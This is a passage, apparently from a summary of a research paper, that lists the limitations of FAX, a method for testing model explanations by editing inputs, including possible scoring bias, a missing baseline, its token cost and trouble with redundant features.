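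They acknowledge several limits:

- The predictions come from the explanation itself, so an explanation that describes a few simple behaviors may get an easier test than one that covers more.
- They did not compare FAX with a system that runs the explained model equally often without targeting specific claims.
- All of the language models came from one family, and no people took part in the evaluation.
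- FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without testing.
- The method needs permission to run the model and a way to edit its inputs meaningfully.

The first limit could favor FAX in particular, because FAX and the scoring both check claims by editing game states, so FAX's explanations are likely to contain the kind of fact that raises the score. Single edits also have the same trouble with redundancy as occlusion. If "excellent" and "superb" both appear, FAX could discard a true statement that "excellent" was sufficient.
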